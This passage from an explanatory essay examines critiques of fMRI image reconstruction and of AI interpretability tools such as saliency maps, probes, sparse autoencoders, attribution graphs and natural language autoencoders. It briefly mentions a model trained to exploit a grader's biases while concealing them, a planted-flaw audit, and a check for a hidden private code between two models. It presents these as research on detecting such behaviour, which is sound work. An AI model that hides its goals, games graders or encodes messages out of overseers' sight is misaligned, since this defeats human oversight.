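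They then trained and tested both systems on Deeprecon, a dataset designed to exclude from training the kinds of picture used for testing. The reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the systems produced realistic scenes that bore little relation to the shapes. An older method, iCNN, which does not rely on a text-guided generator, gave faithful results on both datasets. One of the critics, Yukiyasu Kamitani, had helped to develop iCNN and Deeprecon, so the comparison was not neutral, but it used public data and code, which makes it easier for others to check.

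The critics also noticed that Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures for each test photograph and published the one most similar to the original. They shuffled each voxel's values separately across all the test photographs, so that the brain data contained no information about the photographs, and repeated the procedure. Some of the selected pictures still looked convincingly like the originals.

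A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The critics found that the photographs in NSD fall into about 40 clusters, which one can describe with single words such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". Suppose that a system with useless brain data produces a picture from a random cluster each time, and that all clusters are equally likely. The chance that at least one of five pictures comes from the right cluster is

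1 − (39 ÷ 40)^5 ≈ 12%

For about 120 of 1,000 test photographs, the reconstruction would show the right kind of thing, so a researcher could easily fill a page with the best ones.

Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected their pictures in this way. Takagi and Nishimoto later adopted a fairer procedure, generating five pictures and choosing three at random. Selection therefore can't explain all of these systems' success on real scans. The critics also attributed it to the similarity between training and test photographs.

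### Output dimension collapse

The 40 clusters appear in both the training and test sets of NSD. For a typical test photograph, the critics could find training photographs with the same subject and a similar layout. A decoder could therefore do well by detecting that someone was looking at a giraffe, and the generator would then supply a typical giraffe in a typical setting. The critics describe the result as a blend of classification and hallucination.

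They tested this by leaving one cluster at a time out of the training set. For example, they trained the decoder without any pictures of skiing, then checked whether it could still identify skiing from the scans. For many clusters, it was right 0% of the time, and its predictions drifted towards clusters it had been trained on.

The mathematics of a linear decoder helps to explain why. Call the descriptions of the training pictures y₁ to y_N. For any new scan, the decoder's prediction is a weighted sum of these descriptions:

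predicted description = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan determines the weights m₁ to m_N but cannot change the descriptions. If one number in the description represents redness and is zero for every training picture, it will also be zero in every prediction, even if the person is looking at a fire engine and the visual cortex responds strongly to red. The critics call this output dimension collapse, because the predictions are limited to the range of descriptions that the training pictures cover. More complicated decoders can have the same problem.

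More hours of scanning would not help a decoder identify new kinds of picture if people kept looking at the same kinds. In simulations, the critics held the amount of training data fixed and varied the number of clusters it fell into. The decoder never identified a new cluster when trained on only a few, but with enough of them it identified new clusters just as well as familiar ones. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the description, not exponentially. A dataset would therefore not have to include every kind of picture, but it would have to be varied enough for the decoder to learn the features from which new pictures can be built, as Miyawaki's decoder learned small patches from which letters could be built.

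The critics also tested the generators without brain data, giving them the correct description computed from the original photograph. The two text-guided systems produced pictures with similar content that did not look much like the originals, so even a perfect decoder could not have made these systems reproduce what a person saw.

### Does this criticism apply to Brain-IT?

Shirakawa and colleagues warned that any method tested only on NSD could have the same problems. All of Brain-IT's reported results come from NSD, and the paper does not describe a test with shuffled scans. The warning therefore applies, but Brain-IT's scores rule out the simplest version of the problem.

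Imagine a system that always recognises which of 40 equally common categories a photograph belongs to but recovers nothing else. When it has to choose between the right picture and another one, it is right whenever they belong to different categories and guesses when they don't. Its expected score is

(1 ÷ 40) × 50% + (39 ÷ 40) × 100% ≈ 99%

So Brain-IT's 96% on this test does not show that it recovers anything beyond the category. The choice among 1,000 pictures is much more informative. Each category would contain 25 of them, so a system that recovered only the category would have to guess among 25 and would be right 4% of the time. Brain-IT was right 39% of the time. To match that score using categories alone, a system would have to sort the pictures perfectly into about 390 groups. The scans must therefore have contributed a lot of detail about individual photographs, at least for the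 participant in the 1,000-picture test.

Brain-IT's design also addresses one of the complaints. The critics found that the CLIP numbers predicted from brain activity could almost never be used to identify a test photograph among the training photographs. Numbers from VGG, an older image-recognition network that iCNN also uses, did moderately well, and Brain-IT uses VGG to make its coarse picture.

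None of this shows how Brain-IT would perform on unfamiliar kinds of picture. NSD's test photographs resemble its training photographs in layout as well as subject, so a system could recover a lot of detail by combining similar training examples. Deeprecon's geometric shapes would be a harder test for Brain-IT.

A generator's bias can be a problem even when the recordings are much better than fMRI. In *MEIcoder*, Sobotka, Baroni and Antolík (2025) retrained MindEye2 on recordings of 8,587 individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. MindEye2's pictures were fairly sharp but spatially inaccurate. Their own system, which uses the image that most excites each neuron instead of a large generator, scored 0.40 on a measure of structural similarity, compared with 0.28 for MindEye2. They were testing their own design against a rival built for human fMRI, but the result suggests that a weaker prior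 can produce a more accurate picture.

### Replies and newer controls

Developers of these systems have mostly tried to fix the problem. Beliy and colleagues blame generative priors for earlier reconstructions that looked good but did not match the photograph, and they built Brain-IT's coarse picture to counter this.

*Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) proposes a change to the decoder. In an ordinary linear decoder, every voxel can affect every number in the description. But neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively, for example to edges in one part of the visual field. With suitable features, each number should therefore depend on only a few voxels. If it depends on s voxels out of d, theory suggests that an ideal method needs on the order of s × ln(d ÷ s) training examples. For 100 voxels out of 40,000, that is

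100 × ln(400) ≈ 600

which is well within reach of a few hours of scanning. The calculation assumes that the features really do depend on so few voxels, and a practical method may need more data than an ideal one.

Other researchers change the brain data and check whether the picture changes as it should. Zhang and colleagues averaged the brain responses to photographs that fitted a concept, such as "zebra" or "boat". For "winter", they instead derived a pattern from pairs of opposite concepts. They then added the concept's pattern to the response to a different photograph and decoded the result with four systems that differed in both decoder and generator. As they strengthened the winter pattern, the setting of a person on a board changed from water towards snow in all four systems' pictures, while the person's pose stayed largely the same.

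This is good evidence that the pictures depend on information in the brain data, since the researchers didn't instruct the generators to draw snow. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about unfamiliar pictures, because the researchers derived their patterns from NSD, which contains plenty of skiing. The edit may only have moved the description from one familiar cluster to another.

*NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies three such controls to a system that reconstructs both pictures and videos. The researchers altered the brain data in graded steps, removed the data from selected regions, and amplified the signal from selected regions. They report that the content changed in the expected direction and that the decoder was sensitive to regions relevant to what the person saw. If a picture had stayed the same without the relevant data, the generator would probably have been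 producing it alone. The researchers describe the evidence for graded changes as qualitative, so it shows that brain data affect the picture but not how much of the picture they determine.

### Pictures that people only imagine

Nobody else can see the beach a person imagines, so researchers must compare the reconstruction with a stand-in for it. The signal is also weaker than when a person sees something. Imagining something activates the visual cortex in some of the same ways as seeing it, but the overlap is much stronger for meaning than for the position of things in the visual field.

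Zhang, Liang and Zhou reviewed this research in *Seeing Without Seeing* (November 2026). They distinguish between three tasks: holding in mind a picture seen a few seconds ago, recalling a picture learned before the session, and making up an image from a word or description. In the first task, the picture people saw is an obvious stand-in for the image in their mind, but the task may measure short-term memory instead of imagination. In the largest public collection of EEG recordings of imagery, people see the target picture within every trial, so short-term memory and imagination are hard to separate.

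In the review, researchers scored reconstructions against an image only when people had recalled a picture, and all of these reconstructions came from fMRI. No study did this for an image that someone made up from a concept, because there was no picture to compare it with. The published successes therefore don't show that a system can reconstruct a new image from someone's imagination.

The review also compared five systems' published accuracy on seen and recalled pictures, measured by people's choices between alternatives. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for recalled pictures. The systems also ranked differently, so the best one for seen pictures is not necessarily the best for recalled ones. Zhang, Liang and Zhou treat these figures as a warning sign, not a controlled comparison, because the figures come from separate publications.

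Using the original photograph as a stand-in for the mental image can also make the scores misleading. Suppose a volunteer learned a photograph of a red boat but remembers the boat as blue. A perfect reconstruction of the mental image would show a blue boat and lose points. A system would score higher if it failed to detect the colour but drew a red boat because red boats were common in its training data. The review calls the gap between the mental image and its stand-in a systematic bias, so testing more people would not remove it.

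There is still some evidence that the methods can be applied to imagined pictures. The patterns that Zhang and colleagues derived from scans of people looking at photographs also changed reconstructions of imagined pictures in the intended direction. This fits the idea that imagining and seeing share a code for meaning.

### Videos of dreams

Dreams are even harder to reconstruct, because the researcher cannot tell the dreamer what to imagine. According to Diemer, Brain-IT's developers want to make dreams visible. In 2025, Yanwei Fu and colleagues proposed a way to turn fMRI recordings of dreams into videos. Their system decodes images from the brain data, and a language model helps join the images into a story. The researchers collected people's descriptions of their dreams to evaluate the results.

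A dreamer's description can support part of such a video. If the dreamer reports a beach and the video shows a beach, the decoder may have detected some of the dream's content, as Horikawa's dream decoders did in 2013 when they distinguished between two kinds of object. But a few sentences can't confirm the colour of the sky, the people's faces or how they moved, and there is no original video to compare with. Many dreams also jump between unrelated scenes, so a language model that links decoded images into a coherent plot could add connections that weren't in the dream.

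### A null test for reconstructions

Kamitani and Shirakawa use a Bayes factor, the same ratio that gives the strength of a reverse inference, to measure how much a convincing picture is worth as evidence:

strength of evidence = P(convincing | genuine) ÷ P(convincing | not genuine)

A viewer may feel that a system could have drawn any of a million pictures, so that a match by luck has a probability of one in a million. If 90% of genuine reconstructions look convincing, the ratio would then be 900,000. But suppose the system effectively produces only 50 kinds of picture. The chance of a lucky match is 1 in 50, and the ratio is only 45. If researchers also pick the best of 20 attempts, the chance of a lucky match rises to

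1 − (49 ÷ 50)^20 ≈ 33%

and the ratio cannot be higher than about 3. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the difference between the evidence that a viewer perceives and the actual evidence "phantom evidence". A sharper picture increases it, because the viewer imagines more alternatives while the system produces no more kinds of picture than before.

Researchers can measure the chance of a lucky match with a null test:

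1. Shuffle the brain data, so that each test picture is paired with the scan of a different one.
2. Generate a new set of pictures from the shuffled scans. Keep everything else the same, including the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.
3. Score the original and the new reconstructions against the target pictures with the same measure.
4. Compare the two sets of scores. Repeat the shuffling many times to see how much the difference varies by chance.
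5. Repeat the test within one category, for example by exchanging scans only among pictures of giraffes.

The fifth step matters because a system that recovers only the category would pass the first four. Suppose that a similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives these averages:

| Scan used for the reconstruction | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| The right scan | 0.60 |
| The scan of another picture in the same category | 0.55 |
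| The scan of a randomly chosen picture | 0.35 |

The system would score 0.35 without any information about the target, since photographs tend to share features and the generator produces realistic ones. Knowing the category adds 0.20, and the details of the individual picture add only 0.05. A reader who saw just the total score of 0.60 might credit the scan with all of it.

Exchanging whole scans has an advantage over shuffling every voxel separately, as Shirakawa's group did. Shuffling removes all information about the picture, but it also destroys the normal relationships between voxels. A system might then produce poor pictures simply because the input no longer resembles a brain scan, which would make the results from real scans look better by comparison. An exchanged scan avoids this problem because it is still a real response to a picture. Exchanging is also the only one of the two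 methods that works for the fifth step, which needs scans that carry the right category but the wrong details.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose combining controls like these into a single measure of how much a reconstruction depends on brain data, including a comparison within categories. They have not yet validated this measure on independent data. They also drew up ten items that studies of imagery should report, with suggested criteria for each, and checked ten published studies against the list. No study reported every item in a form that a reader could fully check.

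A null test on imagined pictures still uses the learned photograph as a stand-in for what the volunteer imagined. It can show that a reconstruction of a recalled boat resembles the photograph more when the researchers use the right scan, but it can't show whether the volunteer imagined the boat as blue. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a system can handle new kinds of picture, because it may have matched the scan to similar examples from its training. To find out whether it can, researchers have to remove a whole category from the training data, as Shirakawa's group did, and test the system on that category.

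## Whether pictures of an AI model's insides show its reasoning

Interpretability is research into how AI models work internally. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a long-standing goal of building something like a highly accurate MRI scan for these models. He hopes developers will one day give each new model a "brain scan" that is very likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive, then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. He expects this to work within five to ten years, and Anthropic aims to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

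*Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) likens one of Anthropic's tools to the fMRI scans that show which brain regions matter most for a task. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* calls interpretability "the AI equivalent of an MRI" and recommends that US agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses.

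The comparison with brain scans understates researchers' access to AI models. A researcher who has a model's files can read and change everything inside it, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a brain. The researcher can also make a copy with the same structure but random parameters, which cannot have learned anything. Neuroscientists have no such copy of a person, and a dead salmon is a weaker control. Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, told Kahn in March 2025 that within a year or two we would know more about how these models think than about how people do, "because we can just do all the experiments we want".

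### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete access to a system's workings is enough to understand it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had reconstructed all 3,510 transistors from microscope images, and a simulator showed the state of each one while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check every result.

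Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of them. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds numbers, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

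Other methods were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, roughly as a voxel averages neurons, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

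A few results were correct. One pattern in the overall activity followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But a researcher could not have learned from these results that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording could use the wiring diagram to simulate the chip perfectly and predict everything it did, even though the analyses explained none of it.

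A processor is not a brain, as "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges, and it isn't a neural network either. The paper also suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Researchers can test an AI model on inputs that simple. So the study shows that researchers need the right units for describing complete data, but not that such data are useless. Engineers describe the chip in terms of registers and adders. Nobody has a list of the right units for AI models, and the four main kinds of picture use different ones.

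### Heat maps over the input

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most for the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Suppose that a model's score for "cat" depends on the brightness of two pixels:

score = 3a + b

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.9, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the first gets the stronger colour. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel gets the stronger colour. Both calculations are correct. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a pixel, and the product measures how much the pixel contributed compared with a black one. A reader who doesn't know which method produced the map can't tell what the colours mean.

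In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that researchers had been wrong to judge these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. The team replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from another method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed almost the same even when the network could no longer recognise anything. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

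This test is now a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the test on newer networks and includes two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, that divide a photograph into patches before scoring them. On two fully randomised networks, the outlines in these two methods' maps still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals, although the ranking of the pixels had largely changed. The patches come from the photograph, so the map keeps the shape of the object whatever the network does.

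A stricter test removes the highlighted part of the input image and checks whether the model's output changes. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied this test to a detector of AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. Twelve of 17 maps beat a random map on photographs that AI had partly edited, and eight did on photographs that AI had generated completely. Maps that only marked the centre or the edges did not beat the random map on either kind of photograph, nor did any version of GradCAM, although GradCAM had passed the 2018 test.

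Kuturin's team also tested an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No map of that detector beat a random one, probably because the detector barely reacted to the edits and so there was little to explain. The team warns that a map can pass the deletion test and still not be a faithful explanation. The test's result also depends on how much of the picture researchers remove at a time and what they replace it with, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out in a study of breast scans.

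### Probes on a network that has learned nothing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations, much as a decoder reads one off a brain scan. Researchers usually present the results as a chart of the probe's accuracy at each layer. As with a decoder, high accuracy shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes an experiment on a network that had not learned anything. The researchers gave random parameters to BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. They found several at p < 0.05, without correcting for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance.

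The researchers left out the correction on purpose, as in the salmon study. They call this the easy case because a correction would remove the correlations. The probe's success is a harder problem because it has a real cause. Even an untrained BERT gives each word its own fixed set of random numbers. The average of these numbers over a sentence partly records which words the sentence contains, so the probe can learn which numbers go with "terrible".

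To find out what training adds, the researchers compare the trained model with many random copies instead of with guessing. If they use B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random copies match or beat the trained model, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained model.

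They applied this test to 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did reliably better than probes on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. The middle layers of the trained model did pass the test when the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

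A third experiment used place names and a small language model, Pythia-160m. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could predict latitude and longitude from such a model's activations, and had discussed this as a sign that the model contains a map of the world. The numbers that represent each word at the model's input already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the data passed through randomised layers, the figure fell to about 38%. By the end, the trained layers did reliably better than that, so the model had learned some geography beyond its input. But comparing the probe only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much the later layers contributed.

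Besides randomising everything, researchers can run null tests that randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a copy of the model from partway through training. Each control tests something different. Randomising one block, for example, shows whether that block adds anything. Several of these controls don't require retraining the model, so they are practical even for large models.

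### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a method for finding a model's own concepts without listing them in advance. Researchers need such a method because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. The model can still tell concepts apart if only a few are active at once.

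The autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting the model activations as a sum:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately while keeping almost every z at zero. At one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, an autoencoder might turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at a time.

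Researchers usually present a feature as a label and a set of text passages that strongly activate it. Amodei mentions a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found another for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers there amplified it, the bridge kept coming up in the model's replies in unrelated conversations.

To check labels in bulk, researchers have a language model describe a feature from some passages and then use the description to predict which other passages activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on trained and randomised versions of the same language models. The scores were often similar, especially for larger models, but the features themselves differed. In the trained models, they became less tied to single words in deeper layers,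 while in the randomised models many kept responding to just one or a few words. The score measures how easy a feature is to describe, so a feature that responds only to the word "the" can score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide the strongest recent evidence against these methods. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found mostly the common features, which is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous one. TopK recovered nearly all the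 features when they were equally common, so the failure is not inevitable.

The team then trained autoencoders on real language models but forced part of each one to stay random or close to random. These restricted versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
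| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions were only partly random. In one of them, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, enough to learn a good deal. So the experiment doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless, but high scores on these measures clearly don't establish that the features are the model's own concepts.

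Another approach is to build a model that is easier to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated description test where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary model with equally good predictions scored 0.605, and an ordinary model of the same width scored 0.667. This is among the optimists' best results of 2026, and it does not rely on an autoencoder because it compares the models' actual neurons. But Heap's group found that scores of this kind were similar for trained and random networks. Running the same test on an untrained sparse model would show how much of the improvement comes from what the model learned.

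### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which features alone do not. It draws features as boxes and their effects on each other as arrows. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes these graphs, the tool that Kahn compared to fMRI.

A language model of this type has attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers, which process the information at each word. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the processing layers using features that are mostly inactive. They leave the attention layers as they are. They then calculate the strength of each arrow:

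effect = activation of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". Its effect on that feature is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a feature for naming capitals adds 1.2 and the imitation's error adds 0.3, the total input to the "say Austin" feature is 3.5. The 0.3 appears in the graph as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers delete the less important ones and group similar features by hand.

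Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their best-known example, the model correctly completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "Austin" go together in such sentences. The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and together these features promoted "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" connected directly to "Austin".

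The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The Texas features barely change, and the model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

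The researchers took the California features from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model gave the capital of California. This result is the most persuasive, because the replacement would not have had that effect if the model had relied only on a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin". The experiment is much stronger than reverse inference from a brain scan, because the researchers changed the supposed intermediate step and got the specific answer their explanation predicted.

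In the swap experiment, however, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may have put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The experiment also doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the two-step route compared with the shortcut.

The researchers also selected the Dallas graph from among their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Kahn reports that an expert needs several hours to work out the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

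Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the method works more generally. When they ran the imitation by itself in an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next word as the original for 50% of a set of fairly difficult prompts. The strength of one feature's influence on another in a graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over many layers.

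The method also treats attention as given, so it can miss the most important step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which of three options was the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of a feature marking B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

Outside researchers can now make such graphs themselves and use them to check the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents free software that gets results similar to those of private tools on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. On average, about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features rather than error nodes. However, Korznikov's results show that a good fit does not prove that a tool has found the right features.

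### More than one explanation can fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides the problems with these methods into four kinds:

| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample of data or the random starting point, or the researcher skips a necessary correction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the model poorly |
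| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by treating information that a probe can read as something the model computes |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null tests catch many of the mismatches. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest problem because more data of the same kind would not solve it.

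A tiny network shows how an explanation can pass a test and still be wrong. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals the input. A researcher who tests an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out will find that A alone is enough to produce the right output, and so is B alone. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple, and both are wrong about how the network works.

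The right intervention solves the problem. Suppose that the input is 0 and the researcher sets one of the parts to 1:

| | Output if A is set to 1 | Output if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of "only A" | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of "only B" | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of "A and B" | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation matches the real network. In this example, the researcher knows which parts to change. But in a large model, several routes may lead to the same answer, and some may take over only when others fail, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the possible explanations.

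Pictures of a real model's workings can disagree with each other. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares three ways of scoring which inputs matter to networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the highest-scoring location changed the network's decision about half the time, and the three methods were almost equally good at finding such locations. But they disagreed about which family of inputs mattered most. A reader who saw only one of the three pictures would have no reason to suspect that the other two were different.

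*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that survives the tests instead of picking one. For the tiny network before any intervention, that would mean saying that either part is sufficient and that the data can't show which one the network relies on. This is accurate, though less satisfying than a diagram with a single path.

### Predictions that held up

Defenders of interpretability can reply that its best results have survived tests that a false explanation would probably fail. The answer "Sacramento" is one example. Another comes from a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to satisfy the known biases of an automated grader and not to mention them. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features they had found to be related to the grader's biases, the probability of such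 a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

In that case the researchers knew what they were looking for. Amodei describes a fairer test, in which one team introduced a flaw into a model and several other teams had to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is better evidence that the tools can help find an unknown problem, though the teams could also use other methods.

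An intervention can work even if the features it uses are not the units in which the model computes, so success is not always strong evidence that they are. In Korznikov's experiments, partly random features worked as well as trained ones for changing one fact while leaving others alone. A prediction is stronger evidence when it is specific, when the researchers make it in advance, and when a random version of the method would be unlikely to get it right.

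### Is a useful explanation good enough?

Some researchers think the search for a model's true units is a distraction. In their view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control the model, even if another might work equally well. Engineers use simplified descriptions all the time without asking whether they are the only correct ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but adds that claims of usefulness also need a null test. Suppose a company uses a feature to detect requests for help with fraud, and the feature catches 90% of them. If a simple classifier that reads only the words of the request also catches 90%, looking inside the model has added nothing. If the classifier catches 60%, the feature is useful, whether or not it corresponds to a concept the model uses.

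How good an explanation must be therefore depends on the task. Amplifying a feature to make a model talk about a bridge requires only that the feature has that effect. Amodei's check-up is much more demanding, because developers would rely on it when it finds nothing. As with unresponsive patients, a negative result means little unless the test rarely misses, though a positive one can be convincing. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, a scan based on those features would cover at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

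## Turning a model's activations into sentences

Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. These descriptions are the closest AI counterpart to pictures reconstructed from brain scans. In both cases, a generator converts the data into something people can read or see, and its output can look convincing even if very little of it comes from the data.

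The best-known method comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as turning the thoughts of the company's model Claude into text, which is close to the strong form of the neuro-optimist claim. The paper later warns that the texts can be wrong.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how a natural language autoencoder (NLA) works. It uses three copies of one language model:

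1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one word, which is a long list of numbers from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. It never sees the text that the target model read.
3. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

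The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good rebuild. The reconstructor learns at the same time to rebuild activations from the descriptions. The error is the squared distance between the original numbers h and the rebuilt numbers r:

error = (h₁ − r₁)² + (h₂ − r₂)² + …

Researchers usually report how much better the rebuild is than always guessing the average activation:

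share explained = 1 − (average error ÷ average error of guessing the average)

A perfect rebuild scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not require readable English, and copies of the model produced nonsense without preparation. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had shown Opus passages of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They admit that this prompt "leads the witness". The verbalizer thus learned from another model's guesses what a description of a model's thoughts should look like. This training affects the output whatever the activation contains, as the generative prior does in brain reconstruction.

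The verbalizer and reconstructor could also have developed a private code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### How a false detail can improve the score

Suppose that an activation has only three numbers. The first measures how much the text concerns Korea's royal history, the second how formal it is, and the third whether it names a king. A formal text about Korean royal records that names no king has the activation (4, 3, 0). If the average activation is (0, 0, 0), guessing the average gives an error of 16 + 9 = 25. The verbalizer might produce any of these descriptions:

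| Description | Rebuilt activation | Error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal text about Korea | (2, 3, 0) | 4 | 84% |
| A formal text about Korea that mentions King Sejong | (4, 3, 1) | 1 | 96% |
| A formal text about Korea's royal history | (4, 3, 0) | 0 | 100% |

The second description leads to a better reconstruction than the first, even though it contains a false statement and the first is entirely true. The king's name indicates that the text concerns royal history, which improves the reconstruction more than the error about the name worsens it. The third description is better still, but training can reward it only if the verbalizer happens to write it.

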